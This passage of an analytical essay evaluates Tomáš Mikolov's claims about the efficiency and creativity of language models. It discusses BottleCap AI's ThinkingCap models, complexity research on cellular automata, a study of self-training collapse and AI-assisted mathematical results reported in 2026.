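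An outside developer, khudgins, reproduced the method on a smaller coding model and reported in *Ornith 1.0 9B ThinkingCap* that reasoning on mathematics prompts was 74% shorter. Sedlák reports in *Český AI model od Mikolova a Becka má přes 300 tisíc stažení* that the first ThinkingCap had passed 300,000 downloads by 10 July.

Savings on the later models have been smaller, perhaps because some had less waste to remove. Sedlák reports in *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model* that the second model, based on Qwen3.8, uses 37% fewer thinking tokens on average, with savings ranging from 11% to 66% depending on the test. Sedlák's *Češi vylepšili umělou inteligenci od Nvidie* gives an average saving of just under 23% for the version of Nvidia's Nemotron.

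Sedlák, in *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*, describes two more models, based on Google's Gemma 4 and on Qwen3.8 Flash Next. The free versions save about 39% of tokens on average, and the paid "Pro" versions save 62% and 60%, so Mikolov has a direct commercial interest in the efficiency argument. ThinkingCap supports his claim that language models are wasteful to run, since the saving is large and anyone can download the model and check it. It isn't evidence that models can learn from less data, because Alibaba had already trained Qwen at full cost before BottleCap AI began.

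BottleCap AI also said in May 2025 that it was "very optimistic about the future of LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with the third premise. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would be much like having a hundred times as many machines. If more computing power cannot supply what LLMs are missing, using it more efficiently can't either. The optimism could still fit the premise if some of the company's new algorithms also improve generalisation, as it said they might. That result would matter most for Mikolov's argument.

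## Whether language models can produce something new

Mikolov's third argument criticises both language models and the people who build them. He suggests that the models recombine existing text and create nothing new, though he doesn't put it quite so flatly in his dated interviews. The closest he comes is a remark to TU Delft that models able to grow more complex by themselves "could be a way to make machine learning truly creative", which implies that today's models aren't. His comment that chatbots produce an average message from the whole internet also suggests this, and if they mostly memorise, that would explain why they create nothing new. He is far more explicit about researchers, who he thinks keep producing variations on one architecture.

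### A field that repeats itself

Mikolov told TU Delft that he thinks the repetition comes about because a student who designs a new model has to compete with models that many researchers have tuned for years. It is much easier to download someone else's code, change a few details without fully understanding the rest, and publish the result. "Several dominant ideas are being over-explored," he said. He thinks this locks the field in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though something much better exists further away. He had already told the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2021 that the pressure to publish discourages risky projects.

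Mikolov accepts some of the blame for the herding among researchers. He campaigned for open code and public benchmarks because researchers in his student days couldn't check each other's results, and he conceded that both may have made the herding worse. He would keep them but change reviewing, by rewarding simple new ideas and scoring reviewers on how well they predict which papers succeed. The scoring could easily backfire if success means citations, because reviewers would then do best by guessing which papers will be popular.

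This complaint about repetitive research could be true even if the models are highly creative. Repetition is a problem only if researchers are neglecting a better approach, which is hard to show until somebody tries one. Mikolov is less of an outsider than he was, now that his company modifies existing models.

### Complexity that nobody designed

His alternative starts from complex systems, in which simple rules produce structures that nobody specified. His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The rules include nothing about moving objects, yet small patterns called gliders move diagonally across the grid, and enthusiasts have built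 working computers from such patterns. Mikolov regards natural intelligence as a product of evolution, and he wants AI that can likewise grow more complex on its own.

One possible way to produce something new is an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps the ones that raise a score, called the fitness function. Mikolov told TU Delft that this is random optimisation rather than evolution, and that such algorithms "tend to stagnate rather quickly". He pointed out that the Game of Life produces new patterns without any randomness. Stagnation is a real problem, but randomness probably doesn't explain it, because natural evolution also depends on random mutations. A fixed goal is a more likely cause. Once a population has done all it can to raise one score, it has no pressure to change further, whereas living things keep changing the conditions in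 which others have to survive.

Evolutionary search can also work better with a language model inside it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses an LLM to propose changes to programs and keeps the programs that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results, so the achievement was mostly in covering such a wide range of problems.

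### Measuring complexity in Prague

Searching for systems that grow more complex requires an automatic way to recognise them. Hugo Cisneros, Josef Sivic and Mikolov developed such a method for cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes the Game of Life, in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019). Cisneros and Sivic were already working at CIIRC in Prague, which Mikolov joined in 2020.

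File compression gives a rough measure of complexity, since a compressor shrinks repetitive patterns a lot and random noise very little. But interesting automata come somewhere in the middle, and so do some dull ones. The three researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict each cell from its neighbours at one time, T, and then tested the same network on the grid τ steps later:

score = (network's error at time T) ÷ (network's error at time T + τ)

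The score is high if the patterns the network learned at time T still help it later, and low if the system has since become disordered in new ways.

To check the score against human judgement, they looked at 500 random rules and labelled 46 of them interesting. On the 150 rules they had set aside for testing, a classifier based on the score was right about 143 (95.3%), only slightly better than the 135 (90%) it would have got right by calling every rule uninteresting. The ranking is better evidence, because the 100 highest-scoring rules included 41 of the 46 interesting ones, and a random 100 would have included about 9. Among thousands of further random rules, the score helped them find some in which gliders appeared spontaneously and others in which small structures interacted and made copies of themselves.

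The method therefore finds patterns that people consider worth looking at, but nothing on these grids learned to do a task. As a possible next step, the paper suggests giving more computing resources to the parts of a system with the highest complexity scores. That would turn complexity into a fitness function, which is an odd proposal for researchers who hope to avoid any objective, and the system might stagnate like the algorithms Mikolov criticises.

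The group's *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) presents a way to view large grids in coarser form, which makes the computations in them visible. *Benchmarking Learning Efficiency in Deep Reservoir Computing* (Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, 2022) examines the speed of learning. In reservoir computing, the input passes through a system with complicated dynamics, and only a simple output layer is trained. On increasingly difficult tasks that required abilities such as memory and logic, reservoirs learned faster than standard networks, including transformers, with comparable accuracy. This is encouraging for someone who cares about data efficiency, although the tasks are artificial and far simpler than conversation.

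Cisneros's thesis, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023), lists its main contributions as the complexity score, the viewing method, the learning benchmark and a review of the literature. None of these is a system comparable to an LLM, and research on this idea has not yet produced one. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the few researchers working on it had a tiny fraction of the money that companies spend on LLMs. But Mikolov's first language models clearly beat their rivals on a student's budget, and his work on complex systems has had no similar early success.

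### A model that trains on its own output

In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024), Herel and Mikolov tested whether an existing language model could develop by building on its own earlier output, as people build on their earlier thoughts. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They had the model write a passage of up to 200 tokens, applied a training step that made the passage more probable, and repeated the process. The model's predictions of Wikipedia text got worse with each round. In the example they print, the model rambled about cannabis law after 50 rounds, repeated a sentence about a "final" release after 100, and had collapsed by round 133. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, collapsed sooner. Herel and Mikolov took this as a limitation of current architectures and suggested exploring entirely new kinds of models.

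The training step itself explains much of the result. It changes the parameters roughly in proportion to

w · ∇ ln p(s)

where p(s) is the probability the model gave to its own passage s, ∇ gives the direction that raises this probability fastest, and the weight w is 1 for every passage. Good and bad passages get the same push. If the model sampled passages exactly according to its own probabilities, the pushes would cancel out on average:

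Σ p(s) · ∇ ln p(s) = Σ ∇p(s) = ∇1 = 0

Herel and Mikolov sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so each round probably pushed the model further towards its most common outputs. Nothing from outside corrected it. A scientist who never ran an experiment or heard an objection might not do much better, so the collapse is weak evidence that language models in particular can't produce something new.

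*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026), which cites this work, examines five older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and finds that the damage is uneven. Surface features become more common, while deep syntax disappears. Herel and Mikolov also warned that future models would train on a web full of machine-written text. The worry is reasonable, but models have kept improving in the two years since.

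### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a strict test of the claim that language models create nothing new, because the training data cannot contain an answer that nobody has found.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably spaced square grid gives about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs for some constant c, and the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Refuting him requires a fixed ε > 0 and arrangements of ever more points with over n^(1 + ε) such pairs. An internal OpenAI model found such arrangements in May 2026. According to *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI used no fine-tuning or prompting specific to the field. The model produced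 the new construction, while people supplied the question and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is a map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had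 suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the answer. Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the model only replayed text or got lucky.

Alpöge and Claude went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies that the standard estimate Li(x) of the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is never far out:

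|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · ln x

for some constant C, so roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are right. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," Alpöge wrote on 20 November, in a statement that Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

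The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was joint work between Levent Alpöge and Claude. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and steered Claude towards another in which a pair of ideas had a chance of combining, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The unit distance result is therefore cleaner evidence of what a model can do without an expert steering it. But the Riemann hypothesis proof answers a different doubt, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. People had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

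It isn't always clear who had the decisive idea. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Czech Radio's *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of building on his work and refusing him credit. OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Because credit for the approach is disputed, the case is poor evidence either way on whether a model can find a research direction by itself.

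### New results, new methods and new fields

If "new" means a new result, the claim that language models create nothing is false. Their results can still be called recombination, but that is a weak objection, because recombining old material is one way mathematicians create. Every step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier steps, whether a model or a person writes it.

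New methods are a harder case. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Nobody had asked for that result, though Claude drew on decades of earlier research. The recent records for elliptic curves fit Mikolov's description better. These curves are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and their rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions from which infinitely many others follow. Quanta Magazine reported in "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (2026) that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

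Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains methods that mathematicians will use for decades or is mostly an enormous amount of routine work around a couple of good ideas. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

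*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) cites a distinction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, between three tiers of creativity, namely interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Finding a brilliant move in Go, for example, is different from inventing Go. People posed all three of the big problems above, in 1859, 1939 and 1946, and none of the solutions has founded a new field. If Mikolov means that models don't found new fields, the results of 2026 don't refute his claim. That is a very high standard, however, since most mathematicians never found a field either, and it usually takes years to recognise that somebody has.

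### Does reinforcement learning change the argument?

Today's reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In its simplest form, the update is the same as in Herel and Mikolov's experiment, except that the weight w, which was always 1 there, is positive for attempts that score above average and negative for those below. The scores bring in information from outside the model, which their loop lacked. The model still has to produce a success by chance before training can reinforce it, but later attempts build on that success, and over many rounds the model can reach solutions that were extremely improbable at first.

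A model trained this way does more than imitate text, so criticism of pure text prediction no longer fits it well. It does fit Mikolov's description of evolutionary algorithms, which try things at random and keep whatever scores better. He could predict that it will stagnate too. Stagnation seems less likely in mathematics, where there is always a harder problem and a proof-checker can score the attempt, than in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is good. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which may not include deciding which questions are worth asking.

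Stanislav Fort, a Czech researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, thinks reasoning models were a major advance. In early 2026 he argued that they had improved enormously in a year and could now solve long, difficult intellectual tasks in many fields. In programming, he thought, AI was close to doing the same kind of work as elite specialists with little supervision. Mikolov, by contrast, had compared progress up to 2024 to the gradual improvement of an aeroplane. Fort is chief scientist of Aisle, a company whose AI finds and repairs security flaws in complex software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Finding a previously unknown flaw is a modest but real example of producing something new. Fort was not answering Mikolov, and he too has a commercial interest in the technology he praises.

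Mikolov does not appear to have commented publicly on the mathematical results of 2026.
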